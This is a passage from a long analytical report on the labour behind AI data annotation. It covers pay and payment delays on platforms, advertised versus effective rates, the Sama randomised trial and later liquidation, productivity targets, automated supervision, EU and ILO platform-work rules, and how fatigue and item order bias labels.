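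Collecting the money could also take time and cost money. One Clickworker contributor said the platform held his pay for 39 days before sending it to PayPal, and then he had to wait until the start of the next month to move it to his card. The card cost him 120 Egyptian pounds, about $2.50, which is minor for someone who makes $300 a month but a quarter of the month's earnings for someone who makes $10. Another 120 respondents used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their earnings into Egypt.

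### What job adverts offer

Advertised rates in December 2026 look much better than these earnings. On 5 December, AITraining.jobs, which collects adverts from the job boards of dozens of platforms, listed 4,968 open roles, typically at $35 to $150 an hour, with a median of $50 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026).

The rate depends heavily on the field, and even more on the platform. These are the highest and lowest platform medians in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, for roles in any country:

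| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of these gaps arise because platforms recruit in different countries. In law, medicine and finance combined, Surge AI's median of $300 an hour is 25 times the lowest platform median worldwide, but 12.5 times the lowest among roles open to people in the United States. The remaining gap may partly reflect the breadth of these fields, which include both senior surgeons and recent law graduates.

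Simpler or less specialised work in poorer countries pays much less. One advert in OpenTrain AI's *Remote AI training and data labeling jobs in the Philippines* offers people with advanced English $8 an hour to write detailed captions and add precisely timed labels to first-person video. AITraining.jobs lists a Vietnamese voice job at $11 an hour and an English-language job in Nigeria at $15 to $45. Programming skills can offset the lower pay in these countries. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) includes a role for Python developers in Brazil at $45 to $80 an hour, a range that includes the $60 median for all coding roles.

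A rare language can also raise pay. OpenTrain AI's *Remote AI training and data labeling jobs in Nigeria* lists a job transcribing video in Gã and English for $45 to $95 an hour. Gã is spoken mainly around Accra, in Ghana, so OpenTrain can't have many people in Nigeria to choose from.

AITraining.jobs may earn a commission when somebody signs up to a platform through one of its links, so it benefits if the work looks attractive. Its figures seem to be a fair summary of what platforms advertise, but adverts are a poor guide to what people earn. The median counts each advertised rate equally, regardless of how many people the platform hires or how many hours they get. A $300 role might employ three doctors for an afternoon, while a $15 role might employ 500 people for a year. Some adverts are also old, such as AfterQuery's for general data annotators at $43 an hour, which has been up for more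 than a year.

The word "hour" can also be misleading. One advert on the site offers Arabic transcribers up to $110 per "audio hour", a piece rate for each hour of recording. If an hour of recording takes five hours to transcribe, the pay is at most $22 per hour of work.

Some workers say they were paid less than the advertised rate. According to AlgorithmWatch, Steve McKinney, a former contractor, sued Scale AI in December 2024, alleging that he was promised $25 an hour when he applied and received only part of it.

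### Extra money and rent money

The same hourly earnings can suit one annotator and leave another short of money. A teacher who makes $13.33 an hour on Sunday evenings can put it toward a better holiday, and she can manage without it if the tasks run out. Someone who pays her rent from annotation also needs to know how many hours she'll get each month.

Someone who needs $60 by Friday may earn less per hour than a teacher with the same skill who can log in when there are plenty of tasks and log off when there aren't. The person who needs the money has to wait through the quiet periods and take whatever turns up. Krista Pawloski, the Mechanical Turk worker and organiser, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she and others used to leave their computers on overnight and start work at 3 a.m. if good jobs appeared. An Outlier contributor in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch about getting an email at about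 1 a.m. and finding the tasks gone by morning.

A trainer for the annotation company Mindy Support told AlgorithmWatch that the pay rate was above the national minimum wage, but there were too few tasks to make a living from.

The surveys suggest that annotators with another job can still need the money from platforms. In Egypt, nearly half of the respondents had another job, yet three quarters said they depended on platforms to earn enough to pay their bills. About 47% lived in households with a total income of less than about $169 a month. For them, $30 from a platform could pay for electricity and part of the food.

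Whether an hourly rate is worth accepting depends on what the household would go without and what else the annotator could do with the time. A Telus worker in Pennsylvania told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she works at home while her daughter plays and naps, because she can't afford childcare. Her household's bills come to $3,800 a month and leave almost nothing over. If she earned $14 an hour and childcare cost $10 an hour, an office job would have to pay more than $24 an hour, before counting travel, to leave her better off. So she may have good reason to choose a job that she also thinks pays too little.

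### Is the pay fair if it beats the local alternatives?

A common defence of low pay in annotation is that the workers' other options are worse. Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Annotators choose the job freely and know what it involves.
2. It leaves them better off than the other work they could get.
3. If a job leaves willing workers better off, its pay is fair.
4. So the pay is fair.

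In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) worked with Sama, an annotation firm, to test whether the job leaves people better off. They randomly assigned 1,115 young applicants for Sama's training course, which Sama aimed at people from poor parts of Nairobi, to three groups. One group of 548 got ten days of training and a referral for a job at Sama. Another 286 got only the training, and a control group of 281 got neither.

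About half of the people with referrals went on to work at Sama. Two and a half years after the start, the referral group as a whole, including those who had never worked there, was earning about 18,400 Kenyan shillings a month, 37% more than the control group's 13,440. Unemployment was 10 percentage points lower in the referral group. Women with referrals earned 60% more than women in the control group, while the difference for men was 26%.

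The referral group earned 37% more but also worked 22% more hours, so average pay per hour was only about 12% higher. Most of the extra money came from extra work. That was still valuable to people who had been short of work, and 30% of the control group had no job. The referral group also saved more, relied less on money from relatives and the government, and placed themselves half a rung higher on a ten-rung ladder of life satisfaction.

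This is strong evidence that a job at Sama was better than the alternatives for the people who applied. Because referrals were random, the difference can't be due to more ambitious people choosing annotation. The control group's earnings show what comparable applicants earned instead, for example from casual self-employment, which is a much better benchmark than the minimum wage.

Sama's pay was low by other standards, however. Entry-level staff received an average of $301 a month, including benefits, for about 22 nine-hour shifts, or about $1.52 an hour. Atkin and colleagues call this wage generous because it was about 2.5 times the formal minimum. The same wage could also fit a TIME investigation, mentioned in UCLA Anderson Review, which reported that Sama's workers in Kenya typically got less than $2 an hour to clean offensive content out of text for ChatGPT.

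#### Insecure work

A job that pays more per month can still leave someone worse off if it doesn't last. Imagine that a woman in Nairobi leaves a shop job at $180 a month for an annotation job at $301. If the annotation job ends after seven months and she spends the next five looking for work, she earns $2,107 that year, compared with the $2,160 she would have earned at the shop.

At the time of the trial, Sama's entry-level staff stayed for an average of 25 months, which is long enough for most people to gain financially overall. People who had left Sama also seemed to earn more than the control group, though this comparison is weaker because who left wasn't random. The trial ended before Sama's layoffs and liquidation. It is also weak evidence about contractors on Clickworker or Outlier, who can lose their work without being dismissed.

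#### What people know when they accept

After 16 months, the group that got only the training was earning less than the control group on one of Atkin and colleagues' two measures. Its earnings also looked lower on the other measure, but the result was not conclusive. The gap had closed by the end, but only for men. Atkin and colleagues think trainees held out for something better because the course had raised their hopes of a technical job without giving them a way to get one.

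Platform contractors take a similar risk when they train without pay for a project that may never start. The platform can estimate much better than they can how many people who pass a test will get work. If a contributor accepts $15 an hour and can't foresee that a quarter of her time will be unpaid, it's hard to say that she knows what she is agreeing to. Platforms could at least address this at little cost by publishing typical effective earnings beside the advertised rate, since they already record tasks, timers and logins.

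#### The cost of living

Annotation work can pay more than every local alternative and still not pay enough to live on. A Telus worker in Richmond, Virginia, worked eight hours a day for $14 an hour, about $12 after tax, and couldn't afford necessities. A quarter of the union survey's respondents relied on public assistance such as food aid.

Employers can reply that they don't set the rents in Richmond, and that annotators would be worse off if they lost their jobs because somebody thought the work unfair. This is a good reason not to close the firm, but a much weaker reason not to raise pay, unless higher wages would mean fewer jobs. That depends on how easily clients can go elsewhere. They can have street images labelled in almost any country, but according to Deel, AI labs often need native speakers or experts from particular regions to check a model's answers. A lab that needs Kenyan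 Swahili speakers can't choose annotators on price alone.

#### What the labels are worth

The argument from local alternatives also leaves out how much the client gains. Suppose an hour of labelling is worth $10 to an AI developer, and the annotator's best alternative pays $1.20. Any wage between those amounts leaves both of them better off, so by this standard $1.30 and $9 are equally acceptable. But most people mean more by "fair" than that a wage beats the alternative. They also want to know how the $8.80 difference is divided between developer and annotator.

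One Egyptian annotator told Raymond and colleagues that tasks which paid $20 in Egypt paid $450 overseas. This is one person's claim, and the tasks may not have been identical. If they were, the client paid less in Egypt because an Egyptian with few other options would accept less, not because the work was worth less to the client.

It's much harder to work out what the labels are worth. AWU-CWA and TechEquity compare raters' wages with the rising profits of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, but most of those profits come from other businesses, such as advertising and data hosting. A more useful figure would be the price a client pays an annotation firm for an hour of work. Both organizations want companies to tell workers the difference between this price and their wage. If a client paid $12 for an hour and the annotator got $2, she would know that the other $10 went to her employer's other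 costs and profit, and to any subcontractors in between.

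## Targets, supervision and job security

A monthly salary is steadier than a piece rate, but an annotator's hourly earnings also depend on her target, the number of items she has to finish in a day or a week. If her employer raises the target and she stays late to meet it, she earns less per hour even though her monthly pay stays the same.

### How firms set the target

At the Indian firms that Wang and colleagues studied, annotators had no say in their daily targets. Team leaders often chose the targets themselves, based on earlier projects and the client's deadline. Some firms instead ran a trial on a random sample of the new data. They gave the sample either to three annotators (one fast, one typical and one slow) or to a whole team, and set the target at the average number of items finished.

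Suppose a fast annotator labels 60 images in an eight-hour day, a typical one 45 and a slow one 30. If everyone's target is set at the average of 45, the fast annotator can reach it in six hours and the typical one in eight, but the slow one needs 12.

The average is a sensible forecast. A firm has to promise its client a delivery date, and these three people, working at their own pace, will finish 135 images in a day, which is three times 45. But if the firm turns the forecast into a minimum for each person, the slow annotator has to make up her missing 15 images in the evening. The fast one has little reason to go past 45, because firms praised annotators who regularly met their targets, in a meeting or an email, but paid them no bonus.

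The result also depends heavily on which three people try the sample. If the fast annotator had labeled 90 images instead of 60, the target would have been 55, and the typical annotator would have needed nearly ten hours. In a team of ten, the same increase would have raised the average by only three images.

Firms didn't always adjust the target for the type of task, either. One annotator said his team had to label as many images for semantic segmentation, which meant marking every tree, road and pavement, as for drawing boxes. He said they sometimes missed the target as a result. Several annotators said they preferred "easy tasks", meaning quick ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this preference to the targets rather than to laziness.

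### Rework, overtime and rising targets

Annotators at these firms usually began the day by correcting mistakes from the day before. A checker collected everyone's work before the end of the day and sent back anything that needed fixing. These corrections did not count towards the new day's target, so an annotator with six images to fix, at five minutes each, would start half an hour behind.

Annotators reported spending 8 to 10 hours a day on tasks, and sometimes 12. These figures cover only labelling time, so their days in the office were probably longer. One woman's official hours were nine to six, but she said the work took 10 or 11 hours when the firm wanted to deliver early. When Wang and colleagues asked the annotators whether they were paid for the extra hours, they all said no. On a fixed salary, working 12 hours instead of 8 cuts hourly earnings by a third.

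Firms commonly raised the target as soon as most people could meet it. The same woman's target rose from 30 images a day to 40, then 50, then 65. At the speeds in the example above, 65 images would take the fast annotator almost nine hours and the typical one more than eleven and a half hours.

Some increase is reasonable, because people get faster. Another annotator spent two weeks working out keyboard shortcuts that his training had left out, and became much more productive. But if his target keeps rising, he can't use the time he saves to go home earlier. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it gives workers a reason to hide how fast they can work. An annotator who discovers a good shortcut might do best to keep it to herself, which is bad for both the firm and her colleagues. Wang and colleagues don't report anyone doing this. Most of their interviewees seem to have taken targets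 for granted, and many were surprised to be asked what would happen if somebody missed one. The woman with the 65 images said that nobody told her off, but she still had to finish the work.

Annotators often missed targets for reasons they couldn't control, mainly unclear instructions, poor images, and software that crashed or lacked labels the guidelines required. Firms in a hurry also skipped the few days of training that normally came before a project. People who joined halfway through learned by sitting next to someone who knew the job, which presumably slowed that person down too.

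### Three rounds of checks

Firms had targets for accuracy as well as speed. Each checker usually covered four or five annotators and looked at every label in every file. A senior checker then reviewed a random sample, and a project manager did a final check before delivery. By then, about 98% of the labels were typically correct. Three annotators said their companies wanted no errors at all.

Ordinary annotators can reach 98% with a checker's help. If they get 90% of the labels right and the checker fixes four out of every five mistakes, 98% are right after the first round. But the checker needs enough time to find the mistakes. The annotator whose target reached 65 images said the target for checkers was 250, about what four annotators on 65 images would produce. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than two minutes per image, however many cars and pedestrians it contains. Companies saved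 checkers some time with scripts that flagged missing boxes or labels. The scripts didn't catch the boxes that one annotation tool shifted out of place just before it crashed, so a checker had to know about the fault and look for it.

Checkers compare labels with the guidelines, so they can't do much when the guidelines are incomplete. One annotator's team had to label grass beside roads. The client rejected the finished work because the team hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, which the original guidelines did not mention. The annotator objected that the distinction made no difference in some images, because a fence in front of the grass meant the car would never get near it. He had passed a technical interview to get the job, but he said that people above him dismissed his technical objection as laziness. Only one of the 25 annotators could remember a client adopting a suggestion, which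 was to add a magnifying-glass icon to the labelling tool.

Firms also supervised annotators partly through software. They blocked most websites on the laptops they issued and periodically tested annotators' speed and accuracy. One client hid test items among the ordinary ones to find annotators who might be struggling. But in an office, a poor score could lead to extra training, and annotators could usually ask a checker what they had got wrong.

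### Supervision on platforms

An annotator on a platform may never deal with a person. Software can time her, compare her answers with known correct ones and determine whether she gets more work. Automated supervision is cheap and can be fairer than a supervisor who has favourites, but it also makes mistakes that a supervisor could easily correct.

If a platform removes anyone who gets fewer than 45 of 50 test items right, an annotator whose true accuracy is 92%, above the 90% cut-off, still has about a one in five chance of failing by bad luck. If she gets six wrong, a human checker might notice that two of the errors came from a vague instruction, but an automatic rule would count all six against her.

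Scores based on how much of a person's work clients accept can be just as harsh. Suppose the better-paid tasks go only to people with an approval rate of at least 95%, and a worker has had 192 of her 200 tasks approved, or 96%. If a bad-tempered client rejects her next three, her rate drops to 94.6%, and she needs 17 approvals in a row on worse-paid tasks to get back to 95%.

Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan annotator, worked for Remotasks, another platform that belonged to Scale AI. In *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, Arets reports Kanyugi's account that he had to keep his webcam on and run tracking software while he worked, and that he never found out whether the company kept the pictures. By his account, the company could also reject a whole batch because one image was badly labelled or he had taken too long, without paying him for any of it. Outlier's time limits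 work in a similar way.

This is the experience of one man, who now campaigns against such practices. But many people in the American union survey also reported being suspended, at least one with little explanation.

Platforms have some reason to keep their detection methods secret. Some people sell accounts, open several at once or paste in answers from a chatbot, and explaining exactly how they were caught would help others avoid detection. But that doesn't justify refusing to tell a worker which rule she is supposed to have broken, or having nobody who can review her case.

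Remotasks closed to workers in Kenya altogether in March 2024. An annotator there could have had a perfect score and still lost the work.

### Promotion, and where it stops

At the Indian firms, good annotators could move up quickly. Of Wang and colleagues' 25 interviewees, 22 had been promoted at least once, at one firm or another. The first promotion, from annotator to checker, typically came after about six months, though one person got it after three. Checkers often became senior checkers, but only two of the 25 had risen above senior checker.

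Promotions are scarce mainly because firms need far fewer people at each higher level. With one checker for every four or five annotators, a firm with 100 annotators needs 20 to 25 checkers. If each senior checker oversees five checkers, the firm needs only four or five senior checkers, and perhaps one or two managers. Frequent departures open up jobs near the bottom without adding any at the top.

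Promotion also mattered because it was the only way to get a raise. One woman said her biggest frustration was that none of the companies she had worked for gave annual increases. If prices rise by 5% a year, a senior checker's salary would buy about 9% less after two years without a raise.

Few people seem to move from annotation into technical work. Only one of the 25 had moved into data science. A manager in Kenya estimated that around 10% of annotators could take up technical roles such as software engineering, but Wang and colleagues suspect the real figure is lower. They interviewed too few people to tell, because if 10% of annotators did move into technical jobs, a random group of 25 would still contain one or none of them more than a quarter of the time. Researchers who recruit annotators will also mostly miss the people who have already left for something better.

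Annotators typically left after 12 to 18 months. Managers knew of some who had opened small businesses, such as grocery shops, and others who had gone freelance. But freelancers need experience with many kinds of projects, and some firms kept annotators on one kind for years. Practice with one company's software did not always carry over to another's.

One manager said that the annotators his company employed directly in its American offices had stayed for more than three years, while those it hired through other firms kept changing. If that is typical, the type of contract influences whether people leave at least as much as the dullness of the work does. The woman whose target rose to 65 images said she didn't want another annotation job because firms hired a lot of people for a project and dismissed them when it finished. Mercor's professionals can also lose a project at short notice.

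Wang and colleagues found that some firms also wanted turnover, because they thought new people would bring more diversity. But these firms kept recruiting from the same kinds of places, so they replaced experienced annotators with similar people who knew less.

People who work in the same office can have very different job security. Before he joined Remotasks, Kanyugi worked at CloudFactory in Nairobi, where regular employees got insurance, a pension, bonuses and maternity leave. Freelancers got paid for the hours they worked and had no guarantee of a place after an illness. Kanyugi earned about $180 a month and spent about $80 of it on travel.

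### The rise and liquidation of Sama

Leila Janah founded Samasource, later called Sama, in San Francisco in 2008. She wanted to split technology companies' data work into small tasks that people in poor countries could do after a few weeks of training, so that they could earn their way out of poverty. Sama began as a non-profit and became a for-profit business in 2019, with the original non-profit as a shareholder. The randomised trial in Nairobi gave some support to Janah's idea.

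Sama's work for Meta was its biggest opportunity, but it also made the company dependent on one client. In *Kenya*, a Financial Times article, Criddle and Murgia (2023) report that Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data and that Sama took on around 1,500 people. Within two years, staff in Nairobi were also moderating Facebook, which meant looking at beheadings and child abuse to decide what Meta should remove. In 2019 Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, a moderator who had organised a strike and tried to start a union. Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over working conditions and alleged union-busting. Sama denied any wrongdoing.

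In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop moderating content, cut about 200 staff and concentrate on labelling. This led to a second lawsuit, by 185 former moderators. Their main claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, were that Sama never issued a proper redundancy notice and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone who had worked at Sama. Meta replied that it had never employed the moderators and that a Kenyan court had no power over a company based elsewhere. Settlement talks failed later that year. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused both companies of stalling, while Sama said it had separately reached agreements with about 60 moderators, according to the Centre.

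Meanwhile, Sama continued to label data for Meta. Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on how they treat workers, had given Sama five out of ten in 2023. Fairwork (2025) reassessed the company and listed changes Sama had made. But better conditions did little to protect Sama from losing a client.

The work of Sama's Nairobi staff included labelling video from Meta's smart glasses. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that two Swedish newspapers and a group of Kenyan journalists covered this work early in 2026. Some workers said they had seen footage of people having sex or using the bathroom. Meta then ended the contract, and on 16 April Sama gave notice to 1,108 people in Nairobi. According to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), most of them worked on the cancelled programme,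 which Sama had tried to persuade Meta to keep.

Sama's country head described the loss as ordinary in an industry where "client programs evolve". Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards. A Kenyan workers' organisation said the real reason was that workers had spoken out. Meta had not directly addressed that allegation when WeeTracker published *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired*. The timing fits both accounts. A client might leave because workers talked to the press, or because the coverage exposed how the contractor handled private video, and an outsider can't tell which happened. Either way, the people who labelled the footage lost their jobs, though they had not decided to collect it.

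In April, Sama still planned to continue with other annotation work. On 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* on a letter telling creditors that the company was closing down and selling its assets because of the lawsuits.

Losing Meta's contract probably mattered a great deal in Sama's collapse. Sama had survived more than four years of legal trouble while it had Meta's business, but it lasted less than seven months after the April notices. The lawsuits may have contributed too. The 185 moderators are asking for $1.6 billion, according to WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub*, and a claim of that size could frighten off lenders and new clients before any judge ruled on it. Legal costs may also have left Sama too weak to recover from losing the contract. Without the company's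 accounts, nobody can say how much each contributed.

The workers' side also disputes who is responsible. The Oversight Lab, a group that campaigns on technology companies' conduct in Africa, wants compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, summarises the group's argument that outsourcing leaves workers to pursue a contractor while the client benefits. Because of Sama's liquidation, the company may have little left to pay the moderators even if they win against it, so much depends on whether they can also win against Meta.

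### What annotators have done about it

In September 2024, Kenyan judges rejected Meta's appeal against being sued in the country by the moderators. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists an announcement by Foxglove, a British group that supports the moderators, that their case could go to trial. The ruling means that hiring through a contractor doesn't automatically protect a foreign client from being sued in Kenya, but it doesn't decide whether Meta did anything wrong.

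Thirty-five Kenyan tech workers say the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that they asked a court to stop parliament from considering the bill, arguing that the Senate had not consulted the public. The workers complained that politicians, who were worried about losing investment, put that concern ahead of them.

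Kenyan annotators also have their own organisation, the Data Labelers Association. At the end of 2023, Kanyugi and nine others formed a group to defend their rights. They wanted a trade union but found it difficult to set one up, so they founded the association in early 2025 instead. All ten had trained other annotators and still had their contact details, which helped the association reach 800 members within a few months. Arets reports that most members keep their membership secret because they fear what the platforms might do.

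*'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the association's demands include better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. The association has also been working with the labour ministry and others to draft a code of conduct for employers. Kanyugi said that CloudFactory was already willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses. That would have made a big difference to him when he was spending nearly half his pay on getting to work. But an employer can change its mind, and a voluntary code does little about a platform that has no office in Kenya.

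From 2008, workers on Mechanical Turk could use Turkopticon, a browser add-on built by the researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, to rate clients on how promptly and fairly they paid and whether they answered messages. Other workers saw these ratings beside the client's tasks, whereas usually only clients had scores to go by.

Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, tested whether the ratings were useful. They did tasks for clients with different reputations and found that the well-rated ones paid about 40% more per hour, because their tasks took less time and they rejected less work. In a separate experiment, clients with good reputations also attracted workers faster. So the ratings helped workers avoid bad clients and gave clients a reason to behave better. But the ratings couldn't make Amazon change its rules, and they lost their purpose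 when Amazon shut Mechanical Turk.

### Which annotators the law protects

Employees have some legal protection when they are laid off. Sama issued its April notices under section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which requires a month's notice and severance pay of at least 15 days' wages for each full year of service. When Remotasks left Kenya, its contractors were not entitled to either, because the law did not treat them as employees.

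The European Union's platform work directive, adopted in 2024, tries to close this gap. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes she is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Compulsory tracking software and strict time limits would help an annotator make her case. It would be harder for someone who picks occasional tasks and does them unsupervised.

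Other parts of the directive also protect people who really are self-employed. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The platform has to give its reasons in writing and reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review, so an Outlier contributor in Portugal should no longer lose an account without learning why. The platform may not collect data about people when they aren't working, or use automated systems to process data about their emotional state.

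EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. A contractor generally can't enforce them against a private platform until her country has done so.

The directive covers work that people do inside the EU, wherever the platform is based. A German platform has to follow it for a contributor in Lisbon but not for one in Cairo. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency through which governments, employers and unions agree labour standards, has been negotiating standards that could apply more widely. In June 2025 its members decided to aim for a binding convention on platform work, with a more detailed recommendation alongside it, and left the final negotiations for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it and normally takes effect a year after the first two ratify, so one adopted in June 2026 could not protect anyone before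 mid-2027.

| Annotator | EU directive | ILO convention, if her country ratifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier contributor in Portugal | Yes | Yes |
| Clickworker contributor in Egypt | No | Yes |
| Doctor on Mercor in the United States | No | Yes |
| Employee in an annotation firm's office in India | No | Probably not |

The American doctor shouldn't expect much, since the United States has ratified only 14 of the ILO's more than 190 conventions. The Indian employee already has an employment contract, and she complains mostly about unpaid overtime and rising targets. Any remedy for those depends on Indian labour law and on whether anyone enforces it at her firm.

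## Fatigue, boredom and distress

An annotator who feels terrible after a day's labelling may be tired, bored or upset, and these have different causes and remedies. Rising targets and unpaid overtime, for example, cause fatigue.

Fatigue is a fall in the ability to concentrate or judge well that comes from continued effort and eases with rest. Boredom comes from repetition and eases with variety, so even a well-rested annotator can be bored ten minutes into the day. Distress comes from disturbing material, such as descriptions of child abuse, and may last long after the annotator has left the job.

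An employer who confuses boredom with distress will waste money on the wrong remedy. Counselling can't do much for someone who is bored after months of drawing boxes around cars, and more varied work won't help someone who has nightmares about the violent videos they label if the new tasks are just different violent videos.

### A day of labelling hate speech

An annotator who labels tweets as hateful, offensive or neither all day may become tired, bored or distressed. If she has to read a sarcastic tweet three times late in the afternoon to see whom it insults, but would have understood it at once the next morning, she is tired. If she stops paying attention by the two hundredth copy of the same insult, but becomes alert again when she gets tweets in unfamiliar slang, even though they are harder, she was bored. If she keeps thinking about a threat against a child after work, she is distressed,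 and neither sleep nor different tweets are likely to help much.

A crowd worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) said that on other tasks they "would just keep going", but that with hate speech they had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes. This looks like distress, but hate speech may also be harder to label. Other participants looked up words in Urban Dictionary, an online guide to slang, and said they had to keep up with changing ideas of what counts as hateful. Distinguishing distress from difficulty would require knowing how often the worker needed a break from an equally hard but harmless task, such as deciding whether film reviews are sarcastic.

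Fatigue, boredom and distress also affect each other. Distress can ruin an annotator's sleep and leave her tired. A break takes her away from the effort, the repetition and the material all at once, so if she feels better afterwards, it's still unclear which one was the problem. If she says she has got used to distressing tweets, she may be coping well or she may have gone numb, which is a common symptom of trauma.

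### What happens to labels as people go on

Tired or bored annotators may make mistakes that lean in one direction. These do more damage than random mistakes because they don't cancel out.

*Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck's doctoral dissertation (2025), includes a study of this drift conducted with four colleagues. The study extended an experiment, also described in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), in which people in the United States recruited through Prolific each labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000. They marked hate speech and offensive language, each using one of five versions of the screen. Beck and colleagues estimated how the chance of either label changed with the number of tweets a person had already labelled.

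Annotators became less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they labeled more tweets. The fall was statistically significant, but Beck describes it as small. The order of the questions can also matter a good deal. In an earlier experiment that *Annotation Sensitivity* cites, annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when asked about hate speech first, and in 39.3% when asked about offensive language first.

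Labeling fifty tweets probably takes less than half an hour, so the study can't show whether the drift continues through a full shift or levels off after the first hundred tweets. Researchers often don't account for the order in which annotators see items. *Who and What?* (2026), which examines how annotators' characteristics affect their labels for offensive language, acknowledges this limitation.

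### Four possible reasons for the drift

Fatigue could lead annotators to label fewer tweets as hateful, because an annotator has to notice something, such as a coded word or a sarcastic tone, before she calls a tweet hateful. If she notices nothing, she picks "neither".

Learning could have the same effect. A beginner might flag every tweet with a swear word, then realise that many are jokes between friends. Her later labels would then be better than her early ones.

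Habituation means reacting less to something after repeated exposure. After twenty vicious tweets, a slightly nasty one can seem harmless.

Finally, the annotator may just want to finish. If answering "hateful" brings up a second question about who the target is, answering "not hateful" saves her a few seconds. Beck found something similar in a different experiment, in which people checked labels they believed an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a label when flagging an error meant supplying the right value.

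A gradual fall in how often people label tweets as hateful fits all four explanations. To separate them, an experiment could give each person the tweets in a different random order. Halfway through, one group would carry on, one would rest for 15 minutes, and one would spend 15 minutes labelling harmless tweets about recipes, which would keep up the effort but interrupt the exposure to hate. The researchers would also remove the follow-up question for half of the people in each group, and mix in tweets that experts had already labelled.

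| If the cause is... | After a rest | After the recipe tweets | Without the follow-up question | Match with expert labels over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Hateful labels go back up | They stay down | They still fall | Gets worse |
| Learning | They stay down | They stay down | They still fall | Gets better |
| Habituation | They go back up | They go back up | They still fall | Gets worse, mainly on milder tweets |
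| Wish to finish | They stay down | They stay down | They fall less | Gets worse, and people answer faster |

There could be more than one cause, and detecting small effects takes a lot of data. Researchers would need about 6,000 labels in each group to have a good chance of telling a rate of 20% from one of 18%. If each person labels 25 tweets after the interruption, that is 240 people per group, and in practice more, because one person's labels tend to resemble each other.

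### How a small drift biases a dataset

Suppose a client has 500 tweets about football and 500 about politics, with 100 hateful tweets in each set. An annotator finds every hateful tweet in the first half of her work but only 80% of those in the second half. (These numbers are invented.)

| Order | Football tweets labelled hateful | Politics tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Football first, then politics | 100 | 80 |
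| Random | about 90 | about 90 |

If she labels the football tweets first, the client will conclude that football fans are more hateful than people who argue about politics, and a model trained on the labels will learn the same thing. If the tweets are in random order, about half of each topic falls in her first 500. She then finds roughly 50 hateful football tweets in the first 500 and 40 in the rest, and the same for politics, so the false difference disappears.

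Random order spreads the error without removing it. The annotator still misses 20 hateful tweets, and the client will underestimate how common hate speech is. Hiring two more annotators won't help if all three see the tweets in the same order. They will tend to miss the same hateful tweets near the end, and their agreement will make the labels look reliable. If each annotator gets a different random order, most tweets will have a mixture of labels made early and late in the work.

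Clients can also check for drift by showing an annotator the same item twice. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing habits in research papers, had two annotators each label 80 items twice. Among other things, they judged whether the writing was annoying. One annotator gave 61 items the same label both times, and the other gave 67 the same label. The first annotator changed a label to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, so those changes had no clear direction.

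The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next. The annotator labelled the two batches on different days, and the rate was flat within each. A change of mood or standards seems more likely than fatigue, which should build up during a session. Because the order was random, the shift affected every kind of paper alike, so the study's comparisons between kinds of paper are more reliable than its overall rates.

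### Variety can make labelling faster

Random order is good for the data but unpleasant for the annotator. In *Paintings, Not Noise*, Knaeble, Nadj and Maedche (2024) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to judge 44 car advertisements. The workers answered four yes-or-no questions about each advertisement, such as whether it showed joy or signs of social status. The 176 answers took about 25 minutes.

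Knaeble and colleagues recruited 200 people to answer the same four questions about the same 44 images, in one of three orders. One group answered one question for all the images before moving on to the next question. Another answered all four questions about one image before seeing the next. The third got the 176 combinations of image and question in random order. The researchers analysed the results of 176 of the 200 participants, after removing those who failed attention checks and some extreme cases.

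| | One question at a time | One image at a time | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| How varied the task felt (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Boredom (0 to 1) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Correct answers per minute | 14.0 | 14.4 | 12.5 |

The random order changed most often, yet felt less varied than answering one question at a time. Knaeble and colleagues compare it to a screen of randomly coloured dots, which contains more variety than a painting by Mondrian but looks duller. People seem to notice variety when they spend a while on one thing and then clearly move to another.

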